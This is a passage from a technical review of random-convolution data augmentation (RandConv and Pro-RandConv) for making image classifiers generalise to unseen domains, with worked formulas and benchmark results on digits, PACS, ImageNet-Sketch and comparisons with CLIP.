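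However, the more images are left unaltered, the more training accuracy a network gains by keeping the shortcut for them. In the toy case, a network that uses texture for unaltered images and shape for the rest is right in 85% + *p* × 10% of the training images. Its gain over using shape alone is five percentage points at *p* = 0.5 and only one at *p* = 0.1. The choice of *p* made little difference on the digits, where average accuracy on new collections stayed between 69.2% and 70.6% for every value that Xu and colleagues tried from 0 to 0.9.

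#### Mixing

The mixing variant replaces the choice between altered and unaltered images with a blend:

new image = α*I* + (1 − α)(*I* ∗ Θ)

Here *I* is the original image, Θ the random filter weights and ∗ convolution. The program draws α uniformly from 0 to 1 each time. The filter in the earlier example turned the red pixel (0.9, 0.1, 0) into (0.41, −0.21, 0.19). With α = 0.5, the blended pixel is halfway between them, at about (0.66, −0.06, 0.10).

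Xu and colleagues introduced mixing because the filtered images can look very different from the originals, and they wanted to limit the loss of accuracy on images similar to the training set. Mixing also removes the sharp division between altered and unaltered images, which should make switching harder to learn. But every blend contains some of the original texture, at half strength on average, so the texture remains more informative than in a fully filtered image.

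#### The consistency loss

Neither setting directly stops a classifier from treating altered and unaltered copies differently. The consistency loss does, by adding a penalty when predictions for the same image disagree. RandConv makes three copies of each image with separate random draws, and the classifier gives each copy a list of class probabilities. The program averages the three lists and measures how far each one is from the average, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

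KL(*q* ‖ *m*) = Σ *q*ᵢ ln(*q*ᵢ / *m*ᵢ)

In this formula, *q* is one prediction, *m* is the average, and the sum runs over the classes. The divergence is zero if the two are identical and grows as they move apart. Suppose that the classifier gives an elephant image these probabilities for "elephant" and "guitar":

| Copy | Prediction | Divergence from the average (0.6, 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4) = 0.226 |
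| 2 | (0.6, 0.4) | 0 |
| 3 | (0.3, 0.7) | 0.3 ln(0.3/0.6) + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.4) = 0.184 |

The divergences add up to about 0.41. Xu and colleagues multiply this sum by a weight λ, which they set to 10 for most experiments, so the penalty is about 4.1. (Their pseudocode multiplies by λ twice, but their text does so only once.) They then add the ordinary classification loss for the first copy, which is −ln 0.9, or about 0.11, with the usual logarithmic loss. Nearly all of the total loss therefore comes from the disagreement between the predictions. If the predictions were (0.7, 0.3), (0.6, 0.4) and (0.5, 0.5), with the same average but a third of the spread, the penalty would fall to about 0.42.

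The penalty discourages the classifier from switching between texture and shape. With *p* = 0.5, the three copies of an image include both altered and unaltered ones in three quarters of cases. If the texture matches "guitar" and the shape matches "elephant", a classifier that switches cues gives these copies different answers and is penalised. It is not penalised when the two cues agree, as they do in 81.5% of the original toy images.

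The consistency loss does not by itself favour shape over texture. A classifier that answered (0.5, 0.5) to every image would incur no consistency penalty, and only the classification loss rules this out. A classifier that relied on the spacing of a zebra's stripes would also avoid the penalty, because the spacing is the same in all three copies.

Lee and colleagues used a related penalty for their game-playing programs. It is the sum of the squared differences between the network's second-to-last-layer outputs for the original and filtered images. They also applied random filters after training, averaging the program's decisions over ten filtered versions of each view.

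### Domain randomisation in simulators

Researchers can build the toy case exactly in a simulator, because they choose every texture. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Tobin, Fong and colleagues trained networks to locate simple objects, such as cones and cubes, on a table. For each simulated image, they gave the objects, table, floor and robot random textures: a plain colour, a gradient between two colours or a checked pattern. They also varied the camera, the lighting and the other objects on the table. The textures were unrelated to the target object, so the network could recognise it only by its size and shape.

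The networks trained only on simulated images, but they located objects in 480 real webcam pictures to within about 1.5 cm on average. A robot using two of the networks picked up the target in 38 of 40 trials. With 10,000 training images, accuracy fell sharply when the scenes used fewer than 1,000 different textures.

*Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) gives the general argument. Each image depends on a relevant property *x*, such as the object's position, and an irrelevant property *e*, such as its texture. If *x* and *e* are independent and the label does not depend on *e*, minimising the average loss over many values of *e* tends to reduce the network's dependence on *e*.

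This argument requires a way to produce an image for any combination of *x* and *e*. Xu and colleagues present RandConv for cases where no simulator is available, but a random filter can't produce every combination. It starts from a photograph in which the elephant already has elephant skin, so the resulting texture still depends on the label even though the filter weights don't.

Random filters also produce a narrower range of textures than a simulator can. *Robust Visual Sim-to-Real Transfer for Robotic Manipulation* (2023) reports that networks located a real cube more accurately after training with detailed textures from the ambientCG collection than with textures generated by simple rules, and suggests that the detailed textures' richer variation could explain this. Random convolution cannot add new patterns, so it would miss much of this benefit.

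### Augmentation as an intervention on style

An intervention sets one property, regardless of what usually causes it, without changing the others. Painting an elephant blue is an intervention on its colour. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes data augmentation as a set of interventions on an image's style that leave its content unchanged.

von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, turned this idea into theorems. In their model, every image comes from hidden content and style properties. Content can influence style (elephants tend to be grey), but style cannot influence content. An augmentation changes only the style. The theorem closest to common practice concerns a network that learns without labels, from pairs of copies of the same image. Training pushes its outputs for the two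 copies together while spreading its outputs over different images as widely as possible. Under the theorem's conditions, the network recovers all of the content and none of the style.

Random convolution does not meet these conditions:

| Condition | Random convolution |
|---|---|
| Content stays exactly the same | Filters blur outlines, destroy small shapes and sometimes erase weak boundaries |
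| Every style property can change | The spacing of wide stripes always stays the same |
| Altered images come from the same source as the originals | No camera produces most of the filtered images |
| Training has unlimited data and finds the best possible solution | No real training run does |

The theorem is also about learning without labels, whereas RandConv trains with them. RandConv's consistency loss resembles the part of label-free training that pulls the two copies together, but the theorem's guarantee does not extend to RandConv.

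The second condition matters in practice because this theory defines content as whatever the augmentation never changes. Stripe spacing therefore counts as content, even if a researcher considers it texture. Von Kügelgen and colleagues warn that the choice of augmentation implicitly decides what is content and what is style, and that this choice needs particular care in medical imaging.

They also tested how much the conditions matter, using computer-generated images of seven kinds of object, such as teapots, cows and horses. When they changed the hues inside the rendering program, the class could be predicted from the trained network's output with a perfect score of 1.00. When they distorted the colours of the finished images instead, the score was 0.42. They explain that colour distortion adds colour combinations that the original images never had, and that the network can match the two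 copies of an image by features other than the class. Random filters of size 1 also recolour finished images, so this result is relevant to RandConv. Training with labels should reduce the problem, because the classification loss penalises a network that discards class information.

Ilse and colleagues ask when an augmentation can stand in for a real intervention. They separate features that come from the domain, such as the colours of a landscape, from those that come from the class, such as an animal's shape. Their condition is that altering the finished image must give the same result as changing the domain features before taking the picture:

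aug(*f*(*h*_d, *h*_y)) = *f*(do(*h*_d), *h*_y)

Here *f* is the process that produces the image, *h*_d stands for the domain features and *h*_y for the class features, and "do" marks an intervention.

By this standard, random convolution partly targets the wrong features. Ilse and colleagues class colour as a domain feature, but texture and shape as class features. An elephant has wrinkled skin because it is an elephant, so the skin is a reliable clue in any photograph, even though it is missing from a sketch. Whether to weaken this clue depends on the images the classifier will be used on.

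Researchers usually can't check whether an augmentation changes all the domain features and nothing else. In a simulation with five domain features and five class features, adding noise to all the domain features worked best. But adding noise to at least three of them gave lower error than no augmentation, and under some conditions this was true even if the noise also damaged class features. Imperfect augmentation can therefore help if it removes more misleading than useful information.

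Augmentation can also reduce accuracy. In one paper's tests on PACS, AlexNet averaged 67.1% on new domains after ordinary training and 74.9% with four selected colour changes, but only 58.8% with every augmentation on the paper's list, including rotations and flips. The paper suggests that animals and people usually stand upright in pictures, so random rotation removes a useful clue even though it doesn't change what the picture shows.

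### Can successive augmentations undo each other?

A network learns from its training set a little at a time. Cho and Chunara (2025), in *Dealing with the Evil Twins*, argue that one random augmentation can partly erase what the network learned from the previous one. This resembles catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old skill while learning a new one.

Their argument concerns gradients, which are lists showing how the loss changes with each weight. Let *g* be the gradient for an image *x*, and suppose that augmentation adds a random change δ to the pixels. For small changes, the gradient for the altered image is approximately

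*g*′ ≈ *g* + *M*δ

where *M* describes how the gradient depends on the pixels. Cho and Chunara measure the agreement between *g* and *g*′ by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. They assume that δ averages zero. More varied augmentations make *M*δ larger, which lengthens *g*′ without adding anything on average in the direction of *g*, so the expected cosine falls.

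The cosine can fall towards zero without becoming negative, so a lower cosine does not by itself mean that the updates undo each other. If δ averages zero, so does *M*δ, and the random parts of the updates tend to cancel out over many steps. The assumptions also fit random convolution poorly. Its filters often change the image drastically, and their weights average zero, so the average filtered image is blank and δ averages −*x* rather than zero.

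Cho and Chunara's experiment is more direct. They trained a network on MNIST digits rotated by 45 degrees, then trained it again on digits at another angle and retested it on the first set. They also measured how many of the network's weights received gradients of opposite sign from the two sets:

| Difference in angle | Gradients of opposite sign (%) | Accuracy on the first set afterwards (%) |
|---|---|---|
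| 0° | 26.1 | 98.7 |
| 20° | 29.0 | 96.5 |
| 40° | 31.5 | 79.7 |
| 60° | 33.7 | 53.2 |
| 90° | 34.1 | 25.2 |

Forgetting clearly grew with the difference in angle. The sign measure rose too, but it hardly changed between 60 and 90 degrees, while accuracy fell by another 28 percentage points. The design also encourages forgetting, because the network finished training on one angle before starting the next and never returned to the first. Ordinary augmentation alternates between different alterations throughout training, so the network returns to each one repeatedly.

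Their remedy is to average the network's current weights with older ones. The program saves a copy of the weights, continues training for a set number of steps, and finds the 80% of weights that have changed most. It replaces each with the average of its old and new values, so a weight that went from 0.5 to 0.9 becomes 0.7. The other 20% keep their new values.

Cho and Chunara tested this with RandAugment, which applies standard image alterations at random. Average accuracy on new domains rose from 71.84% to 78.92% for networks trained on MNIST digits, and from 49.45% to 58.38% for networks trained on PACS photographs. Storing old augmented images and training on them again helped less, reaching 73.67% and 52.23%.

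These large gains do not prove that forgetting was the cause, because averaging weights can improve a network's performance on new data for other reasons, as Cho and Chunara note. Averaging all the weights worked almost as well as averaging the selected 80%, with 77.82% on the digits and 57.01% on PACS, so it mattered little which weights had changed most.

They did not test random convolution, so any effect there is inferred. RandConv's filters vary widely, which could cause the same conflict between updates. But its consistency loss compares three copies of each image before each weight update, so each update accounts for different filters at once, which may already prevent some of the forgetting.

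## Do the trained classifiers recognise new kinds of image better?

Random convolution usually makes classifiers more accurate on new kinds of image, but the gain varies widely. In experiments that Xu and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2021, accuracy rose by more than 20 percentage points on some unseen image collections, barely changed on others, and fell by about five points in one setting. All the networks they tested are small by today's standards.

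### Digits

The small network that Xu and colleagues trained on 10,000 MNIST digits had two convolution layers and three other layers. Training took 10,000 steps of 32 digits each, or 32 passes through the training set. They trained the network five times, testing it each time on the four other digit collections, and the spread below is the standard deviation of the average across these runs.

| Training method | MNIST-M (%) | SVHN (%) | SYNTH (%) | USPS (%) | Average (%) | Spread |
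|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.9 | 33.4 | 42.4 | 79.3 | 53.5 | 4.2 |
| Colour jitter | 62.7 | 39.6 | 46.4 | 79.2 | 57.0 | 0.4 |
| Fixed edge filter | 70.2 | 48.3 | 57.2 | 78.6 | 63.6 | 1.9 |
| RandConv, filter size 1 only | 85.2 | 56.0 | 61.1 | 80.3 | 70.6 | 0.4 |
| RandConv, full method | 87.8 | 57.5 | 62.9 | 83.4 | 72.9 | 0.6 |

The full method uses filters of sizes 1 to 7, mixing and the consistency loss. It raised average accuracy by 19.4 points, far more than the spread. It did not reduce accuracy on MNIST itself, which was 98.4% with ordinary training and 98.9% with RandConv.

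In the comparison of filter sizes, nearly all of this gain came from filters of size 1, so the digit results mainly support randomising colour and contrast. The consistency loss raised the average from 71.2% to 72.9% in the mixing variant, and from 71.3% to 72.0% in the variant that replaces images outright.

Colour jitter, a standard augmentation that randomly changes brightness, contrast and saturation, gained only 3.5 points. Xu and colleagues included it to show that RandConv does more than simply adjust colour and contrast. But MNIST is a poor test of this, because colour jitter can barely change a grey digit. The digit has no saturation to change, and it stays grey and lighter than its background however the brightness changes.

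A random filter of size 1 changes the same digit far more. Suppose the standardised pixel values are 1 for a stroke and −1 for the background in all three channels, and the weights of the three filters add up to 0.8, −0.5 and 0.3 respectively. The stroke becomes (0.8, −0.5, 0.3) and the background (−0.8, 0.5, −0.3), which is a reddish digit on a green background. Another draw might produce a dark digit on a light background. The house numbers in SVHN also come in such combinations, which colour jitter never produces from MNIST. The comparison therefore shows that strong recolouring works better than weak recolouring, but not whether changes of texture matter.

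The Laplacian of Gaussian, an edge filter whose weights are fixed, gained ten points, about half as much as RandConv. Some of the benefit on these digits therefore doesn't require randomness.

Xu and colleagues chose the share of unaltered images and the weight of the consistency loss using average accuracy on the four test collections, which a method for unseen images should not need. This probably inflates the result slightly. However, the average stayed between 69.2% and 72.9% for every RandConv setting they tried, so even the worst setting would have gained nearly 16 points.

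RandConv also did much better than the specialised methods of the time. The best of these, M-ADA, which trains on images altered to make the network fail, reached 59.5%. (The text of the RandConv paper gives the lead over M-ADA as 17%, but the scores in its table differ by 13.4 points.) Adding a standard set of augmentations to RandConv raised its average to 74.6%, while the same set without RandConv reached 56.8%.

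Later methods have scored higher. Cho and Chunara list three that averaged 74.5%, 74.8% and 78.8% on the same four collections, and their own weight averaging did as well as the best of these. Even plain RandAugment came within about a point of RandConv. RandConv was better on MNIST-M (87.8% against 77.1%), which places digits over coloured photographs, while RandAugment was better on USPS (87.1% against 83.4%). USPS digits are white on black, like those of MNIST, so the two collections differ mostly in the shape of the digits. RandAugment includes rotations and other geometric changes, which random filters cannot reproduce. The scores come from separate experiments with different baselines, so small differences between them mean little.

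### Corrupted digits

The larger filters matter more on MNIST-C, a test set of MNIST digits under 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur. Networks with ordinary training scored 88.2% on it, while those trained with the full RandConv method scored 91.6% and so made over a quarter fewer errors. The ordinary networks' scores had a spread of 2.1 points, so this gain is less certain than the one on new collections.

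Xu and colleagues measured accuracy of 88.7% in one set of five runs and 89.0% in another when they used only filters of size 1, hardly better than ordinary training. Adding filters of size 3 raised accuracy to 89.8%, adding size 5 raised it to 90.7% and adding size 7 raised it to 91.2%, but adding size 9 lowered it to 90.8%. The spread in these runs was at most 0.7 points, so the rise from size 1 to size 7 is probably real.

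Recolouring therefore accounts for most of the gain on new digit collections but very little of the gain on corrupted digits. This makes sense, because noise and blur change a digit's fine detail but not its colours, and only the larger filters change fine detail during training.

### Photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches

For PACS, Xu and colleagues began with an AlexNet already trained to classify ImageNet photographs. They fine-tuned it, continuing its training on the new task with images from three of the four domains, and tested it on the fourth. This is easier than single-source generalisation because the network is trained on three kinds of image, although the program pools them without domain labels. Each column below gives accuracy on the domain left out of fine-tuning, averaged over five runs.

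| Fine-tuning method | Photo (%) | Art (%) | Cartoon (%) | Sketch (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.8 | 60.1 | 64.1 | 55.3 | 66.6 |
| Greyscale | 83.9 | 61.6 | 62.1 | 60.1 | 66.9 |
| Colour jitter | 84.6 | 59.0 | 61.4 | 62.4 | 66.9 |
| RandConv with mixing | 86.6 | 61.7 | 64.1 | 69.7 | 70.5 |
| RandConv with mixing and consistency loss | 81.8 | 61.1 | 63.6 | 72.0 | 69.6 |

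Without the consistency loss, RandConv gained 14.5 points on sketches, 1.6 on paintings, and nothing on photographs or cartoons. Sketches therefore account for about nine tenths of the rise in the average. The gain on sketches is three times the spread of the ordinary networks' results there, which was 4.7 points. RandConv also reduced that spread to 0.7.

Part of the improvement on sketches comes from colour. Colour jitter gained 7.2 points on them, and converting all images to greyscale gained 4.8. RandConv gained about twice as much as colour jitter, which suggests that it does more than ordinary colour augmentation. But Xu and colleagues did not test filters of size 1 alone on PACS, so the extra seven points could come from altered textures or, as with the digits, from stronger recolouring.

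Adding the consistency loss to RandConv raised accuracy by 2.2 points on sketches and lowered it by 4.8 on photographs. Xu and colleagues attribute the drop on photographs to the ImageNet weights. When photographs are the test domain, fine-tuning uses only paintings, cartoons and sketches, so the network must have learned the textures of real animals and objects from ImageNet. Those learned features help on photographs, but the consistency loss tends to remove them because it penalises sensitivity to texture changes. Greyscale and colour jitter also lowered accuracy on photographs, though by less.

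RandConv's average gain of four points is hard to compare with the gains from other methods of the period, because published scores for ordinary training differ so much. Xu and colleagues collected results for AlexNet on PACS from several papers, and the average for ordinary fine-tuning ranged from 65.3% to 71.5%, a wider spread than the gain from any of the methods. JiGen, which has the network solve jigsaw puzzles as an extra task, gained 1.9 points over its own baseline. MLDG and CIDDG, which use domain labels, gained 2.8 and 3.6.

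### ImageNet-Sketch

ImageNet-Sketch is a harder test, with 1,000 classes instead of seven. Xu and colleagues trained networks from scratch on ImageNet's photographs, with and without random convolution, and tested them on the sketches. The table gives the share of sketches that each network labelled correctly. Both RandConv variants used the consistency loss.

| Network | Ordinary training (%) | RandConv, replacing images (%) | RandConv, mixing (%) |
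|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 10.3 | 18.1 | 16.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 20.2 | 28.8 | 30.7 |

The gains of 7.8 and 10.5 points are large in proportion to the starting scores, and they show that the method still works with a million training images. An earlier method, from the paper that introduced ImageNet-Sketch, penalises a network if it can predict the label from small patches alone. Its gain was much smaller, raising AlexNet's score from 12.0% to 13.1%.

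Even so, the better ResNet-18 mislabelled about seven sketches in ten. The right class was among its top five answers for 51.8% of sketches, compared with 37.3% after ordinary training. Xu and colleagues don't report how much the ImageNet results varied between runs, so the ranking of the two variants, which differs between the networks, may be due to chance. ResNet-18 improved less on ImageNet-R than on sketches, and its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell.

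### Which images gain the most?

On PACS and ImageNet, the largest gains are on sketches, which have no colour and little texture. The digit results show that random convolution doesn't always help most on images of this kind. The gain was only four points on USPS, which has no colour and hardly any texture, but 29 points on MNIST-M, which has colourful photographic backgrounds.

Both results fit a different rule, that the gain is largest where the colours and surfaces of the test images differ most from those in training. MNIST digits are white on black, which makes USPS closer to the training images than MNIST-M is. When sketches are the target in PACS, the three training domains are all full of colour. When cartoons or paintings are the target, the training images already include flat drawings as well as photographs, so random convolution adds less to the variety the network has learned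 to handle.

Differences in shape probably limit the gains too. A cartoon elephant may have a huge head and a tiny body. Random filters vary an image's colours but not its proportions, so they don't produce training examples with distorted bodies.

Augmentations other than random filters can also help mainly on sketches. In Cho and Chunara's results for networks trained only on PACS photographs, RandAugment raised accuracy on sketches from 42.0% to 57.5%, a gain similar to RandConv's in the easier three-domain setting. Accuracy fell by one point on cartoons and by more than five on paintings. Because ordinary alterations can produce a large gain on sketches, such a gain is weak evidence that a method has taught a network to ignore texture in general.

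### Pretraining with random convolution

The drop on photographs led Xu and colleagues to ask whether the ImageNet weights were part of the problem. Most small image tasks start with such weights because a network that has already learned from a million photographs, a stage called pretraining, needs far fewer examples of the new task. If the weights contain a texture shortcut, fine-tuning has to undo it with only a few thousand images.

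They therefore used random convolution in pretraining, fine-tuning, both or neither, and measured accuracy on PACS as before. These are the results for ResNet-18. The RandConv rows use the mixing variant for pretraining and the replacing variant for fine-tuning, both with the consistency loss.

| Pretraining on ImageNet | Fine-tuning on PACS | Photo (%) | Art (%) | Cartoon (%) | Sketch (%) | Average (%) |
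|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 95.5 | 75.0 | 71.5 | 62.1 | 76.0 |
| RandConv | Ordinary | 94.1 | 76.7 | 73.4 | 77.6 | 80.5 |
| Ordinary | RandConv | 92.4 | 76.5 | 71.3 | 79.7 | 80.0 |
| RandConv | RandConv | 94.6 | 81.3 | 76.3 | 84.2 | 84.1 |

Random convolution gained 4.5 points when used only in pretraining, 4.0 when used only in fine-tuning, and 8.1 when used in both. The combined gain is almost the sum of the other two, so neither stage makes the other redundant. Using it only in pretraining (the second row) is the most useful in practice, because someone could pretrain a network with random convolution once and share the weights, and others could fine-tune it in the ordinary way and still gain more than 15 points on sketches.

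Using random convolution in both stages also improves results on paintings, by 6.4 points, and on cartoons, by 4.8 points. Using it only in fine-tuning had not improved results on cartoons. Sketches still account for about two thirds of the total gain.

Fine-tuning with RandConv lowered accuracy on photographs by 3.1 points after ordinary pretraining, but by only 0.9 points when pretraining had also used RandConv. A likely explanation is that ordinary pretraining gives the network features that depend heavily on texture. Fine-tuning with random filters then spoils these features, and paintings, cartoons and sketches are poor material for learning new ones that work on photographs. A network pretrained with random filters already has features that survive them. The drop is less likely to come simply from ignoring texture, because a network that had learned to ignore it twice should then do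 worse. After fine-tuning with mixing and the consistency loss, AlexNet also scored higher on photographs with RandConv pretraining (85.2% or more) than with ordinary pretraining (81.8%).

AlexNet averaged 66.6% without random convolution at either stage and 73.0% with the best combination, which scored 76.1% on sketches. Xu and colleagues chose the best combinations after seeing the scores on the test domains, but this makes little difference, because all four ResNet-18 combinations with random convolution at both stages averaged between 82.3% and 84.1%.

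A more serious problem with the experiment is that a network trained with the consistency loss processes three altered copies of each photograph at every step, while the ordinary network processes one. Xu and colleagues did not pretrain an ordinary network for longer to compensate, or give it three copies altered in some other way. Some of the benefit could therefore come from the extra computation or from the consistency loss itself, and the random filters may contribute less to the scores than they appear to.

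### Later tests with small networks

In *Adversarial Data Augmentation for Single Domain Generalization via Lyapunov Exponent-Guided Optimization*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) compare RandConv with other methods for training on a single domain, all using ResNet-18. On PACS, RandConv averaged 62.7% and ordinary training 57.8%. The columns of their table appear to name the training domain. If so, RandConv gained 9.5 points over ordinary training when trained on photographs, 5.6 on sketches, 3.2 on paintings and 1.3 on cartoons. It makes sense that the gain is largest for photographs, since the other three domains all look very different from them.

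The second test in this comparison was OfficeHome, a collection of about 15,500 images in 65 classes, from four domains: art, clipart, product pictures and real-world photographs. RandConv averaged 44.1% and ordinary training 43.6%, but RandConv did 2.4 points worse when the classifiers were trained on product pictures. Given the PACS results, a small average gain was to be expected, because OfficeHome has no sketch domain.

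Zhang and colleagues may have taken the RandConv scores from earlier papers rather than training the networks themselves, so this may not be an independent test. Their own method trains on deliberately difficult alterations of each image and adjusts the size of the training steps. It scored 69.5% on PACS and 54.4% on OfficeHome, well ahead of RandConv on both.

In the easier setting with three training domains, Zhang and colleagues report averages of 84.3% for two older methods, RSC and L2D, also with ResNet-18. RandConv's best result was about the same, at 84.1%, but it required special pretraining. With ordinary pretraining, RandConv reached 80.0%. The baselines differ here too, so the methods can't be ranked exactly, but RandConv is no longer clearly better than the others.

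Choosing a bigger network can have as much effect as choosing a better augmentation. *Prompt Disentanglement via Language Guidance and Representation Alignment for Domain Generalization* (2025) reports a PACS average of 85.5% for ResNet-50 with ordinary training. Six specialised methods, including one that mixes the styles of training images, scored lower, between 83.6% and 85.2%. The gains that Xu and colleagues measured on AlexNet and ResNet-18 may therefore shrink on a stronger network, although the six methods do not include random convolution.

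### Vision transformers and web-scale pretraining

Since 2021, many researchers have moved from CNNs to vision transformers, which cut an image into squares and let each square draw on information from all the others. Pretraining has also grown. OpenAI's CLIP learned to match hundreds of millions of web images with their captions. It can classify a picture by comparing it with the class names, without any training on the task (zero-shot classification). Meta's DINO learned from images without captions or labels.

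No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested RandConv on a classifier built on a vision transformer, CLIP or DINO. The recent study with the closest title, *Random Convolutions for Domain Generalization of Deep Learning-based Medical Image Segmentation Models*, used a CNN to outline organs and brain tissue in scans.

What is known is how well these models do without random convolution, and on the test sets above they do far better than the networks of 2021:

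| Test set | Best RandConv result with ResNet-18 (%) | CLIP, zero-shot (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PACS, average | 84.1 | 96.1 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 30.7 | 46.2 |

The CLIP score for PACS comes from *CLIPTTA* (2025), which also reports 88.1% for CLIP's weakest domain. The score for ImageNet-Sketch comes from the survey *Generalizing vision-language models to novel domains* (2025). *Reasoning-Driven Multimodal LLM for Domain Generalization* (2026) tests a language model that accepts images and was trained to reason about what they show. After training on a single OfficeHome domain, the model averaged 89.4% on the other three, while the best of the more conventional methods in the same comparison reached 62.0%.

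These scores do not show that large models have solved the problem that random convolution addresses, because CLIP was very probably trained on many sketches, cartoons and paintings from the web, with captions that name the object. A model trained on thousands of drawings of elephants does not need to generalise from photographs to recognise another drawing of one. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) therefore questions whether the usual tests are still hard enough, and points to evidence that the supposedly unseen domains were present in the pretraining data.

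*When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) examined this by training CLIP models on smaller collections with a controlled mix of domains. Accuracy on an unseen domain improved as the training data became more varied. But when the training data contained no sketches, a model with a ResNet-50 scored only 31.8% on them, one with a small vision transformer scored 8.2%, and one with Swin-T, another transformer, scored 15.2%. Switching from a CNN to a transformer therefore does not in itself make a model good at sketches. Random convolution might well help such models when the target domain is missing from their training data, but this would need testing.

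The closest evidence on transformers comes from a different task and different augmentations. *Evaluation of Randomization through Style Transfer for Enhanced Domain Generalization* (2026) trained networks on video game scenes to label every pixel of an image, then tested them on real street photographs by measuring how well the predicted regions overlapped with the true ones. With a small vision transformer, style-transfer augmentation raised the overlap score from 35.1 to 40.0. A simpler augmentation aimed at colour improved results on one collection of photographs and slightly worsened them on two others.

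The paper suggests that transformers depend less on texture than CNNs do and so gain less from colour changes. If so, RandConv may help transformers less than it helped the small digit network, where filters that only change colour produced most of the gain. RandConv's larger filters, which also change fine detail, might still be useful.

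## Can the random filters be designed better?

Better filters improve on RandConv by about six points on digits, but usually by only one or two on photographs and drawings. The most direct successor is Pro-RandConv (progressive random convolutions), which Choi and colleagues designed in 2023 to correct two faults in RandConv. Its large filters destroy image content, as their experiments with increasingly large filters showed, and a single linear filter gives little variety because it can only reweight the patterns already in an image.

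### One small filter, applied repeatedly

RandConv varies the size of its filter. Pro-RandConv keeps the size at 3 and varies how many times it applies the filter. For each batch of training images, the program works as follows:

1. Draw one set of random parameters: filter weights, sampling offsets, and a contrast factor and brightness shift for each colour channel.
2. Draw the number of passes, from 1 to 10, each with the same probability.
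3. Filter the images, reading the pixels from slightly displaced positions.
4. Standardise each channel, multiply it by the contrast factor and add the brightness shift.
5. Squeeze all values into the range from −1 to 1 with the hyperbolic tangent (tanh).
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 with the same parameters until the passes are complete.
7. Train the classifier on both the original and the altered images, with the ordinary classification loss and no consistency loss.

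After three passes with a filter of size 3, each output pixel depends on a square seven pixels wide, the same width as RandConv's largest filter. But the pixels in this square contribute unequally. In each pass, a value can move one pixel left, stay where it is, or move one pixel right, so the seven starting positions along a row have 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3 and 1 routes to the output pixel. With vertical moves included, the centre pixel has 7 × 7 = 49 routes and each corner pixel has one.

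Three passes of a 3 × 3 filter cover a 7 × 7 square, and pixels near its centre have more routes to the output than pixels near its edge. If every pass uses independent weights, the variance of a pixel's overall weight is proportional to its number of routes, so the centre pixel's weight is typically about seven times as large as a corner pixel's. About half of all routes start in the central 3 × 3 square, which holds only 18% of the weights in a single 7 × 7 filter. Repeated filtering should therefore blur outlines less than one large filter of the same width. After ten passes the full square is 21 pixels wide, but the routes' starting points have a standard deviation of only 2.6 pixels in each direction.

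Apart from effects at the image border, several plain convolutions in a row are equivalent to one larger convolution. Repeated filtering without offsets, contrast changes or tanh is therefore still linear and still can't change the spacing of a pattern. It improves only the distribution from which the large filters are drawn.

### Smoothing, offsets and contrast

The other parts of the block control the damage to the image or add variety. The program draws the weights with RandConv's standard deviation of 0.19, then multiplies them by a bell-shaped profile whose width it redraws at random for each batch. At the greatest width, the four side weights shrink to 61% of their original size and the four corner weights to 37%. At half that width, they shrink to 14% and 2%, so the filter does little more than recolour the image.

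The offsets move the points at which the filter samples the image. Each pixel has 18 offsets, one vertical and one horizontal for each of the nine filter positions. Neighbouring pixels have similar offsets, so lines bend smoothly. The offsets have a standard deviation of at most 0.2 pixels on digits and 0.5 on larger images, but they can add up over ten passes. Pro-RandConv therefore slightly changes the shapes in an image as well as the texture.

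The contrast factor and brightness shift come from normal distributions with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. Half of all draws give a negative factor, which reverses light and dark. The tanh then compresses some brightness ranges more than others, which no linear filter can do. For example, with a factor of 0.5 and a shift of 0.3, the standardised values 0, 1 and 2 become 0.29, 0.66 and 0.86, so the upper of the two equal steps shrinks to about half the size of the lower one.

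An evenly coloured wall still stays plain, because every reading from the middle of it has the same colour, wherever the offsets point.

### Why reuse the same weights?

Drawing new weights for every pass worked less well than reusing the same ones. On digits, the plain repeated filter averaged 78.26% with the same weights in every pass and 74.72% with new ones. RandConv scored 74.84% in the same experiments, so repeating the filter with new weights brought no gain over it. The concentration of influence near the centre can't explain the difference between the two repeated versions, because both have the same number of routes.

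Choi and colleagues suggest that reused weights apply one change more and more strongly, which gives finer control, while new weights apply many different changes and so distort the image's content more easily. The first part is plausible because a convolution multiplies the strength of each regular wave of light and dark by a fixed factor. If a filter multiplies the strength of fine grain by 1.2 and that of a coarser pattern by 0.8, each pass shifts the balance between them by a factor of 1.5, which compounds to about 8 after five passes and 58 after ten. With new weights, one pass may weaken what the previous one strengthened.

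Compounding can also do harm, because a filter that weakens an outline will almost erase it after ten passes. Randomising the number of passes limits this, since the classifier also sees images after only one or two. The explanation is a conjecture, as the experiments compare only accuracy.

The supplement to the paper gives results with different parts of the block switched on, averaged over eight runs:

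| Training method | Digits (%) | PACS, one source (%) | PACS, three sources (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 52.0 | 63.1 | 81.5 |
| RandConv | 74.8 | 67.5 | 82.4 |
| RandConv with random contrast | 77.1 | 67.8 | 83.2 |
| Repeated filter, new weights | 74.7 | 66.5 | 82.5 |
| Repeated filter, same weights | 78.3 | 67.9 | 83.7 |
| Same weights, smoothing | 80.0 | 68.3 | 83.8 |
| Same weights, contrast and offsets | 77.1 | 69.0 | 84.2 |
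| Pro-RandConv (all parts) | 81.4 | 68.9 | 84.3 |

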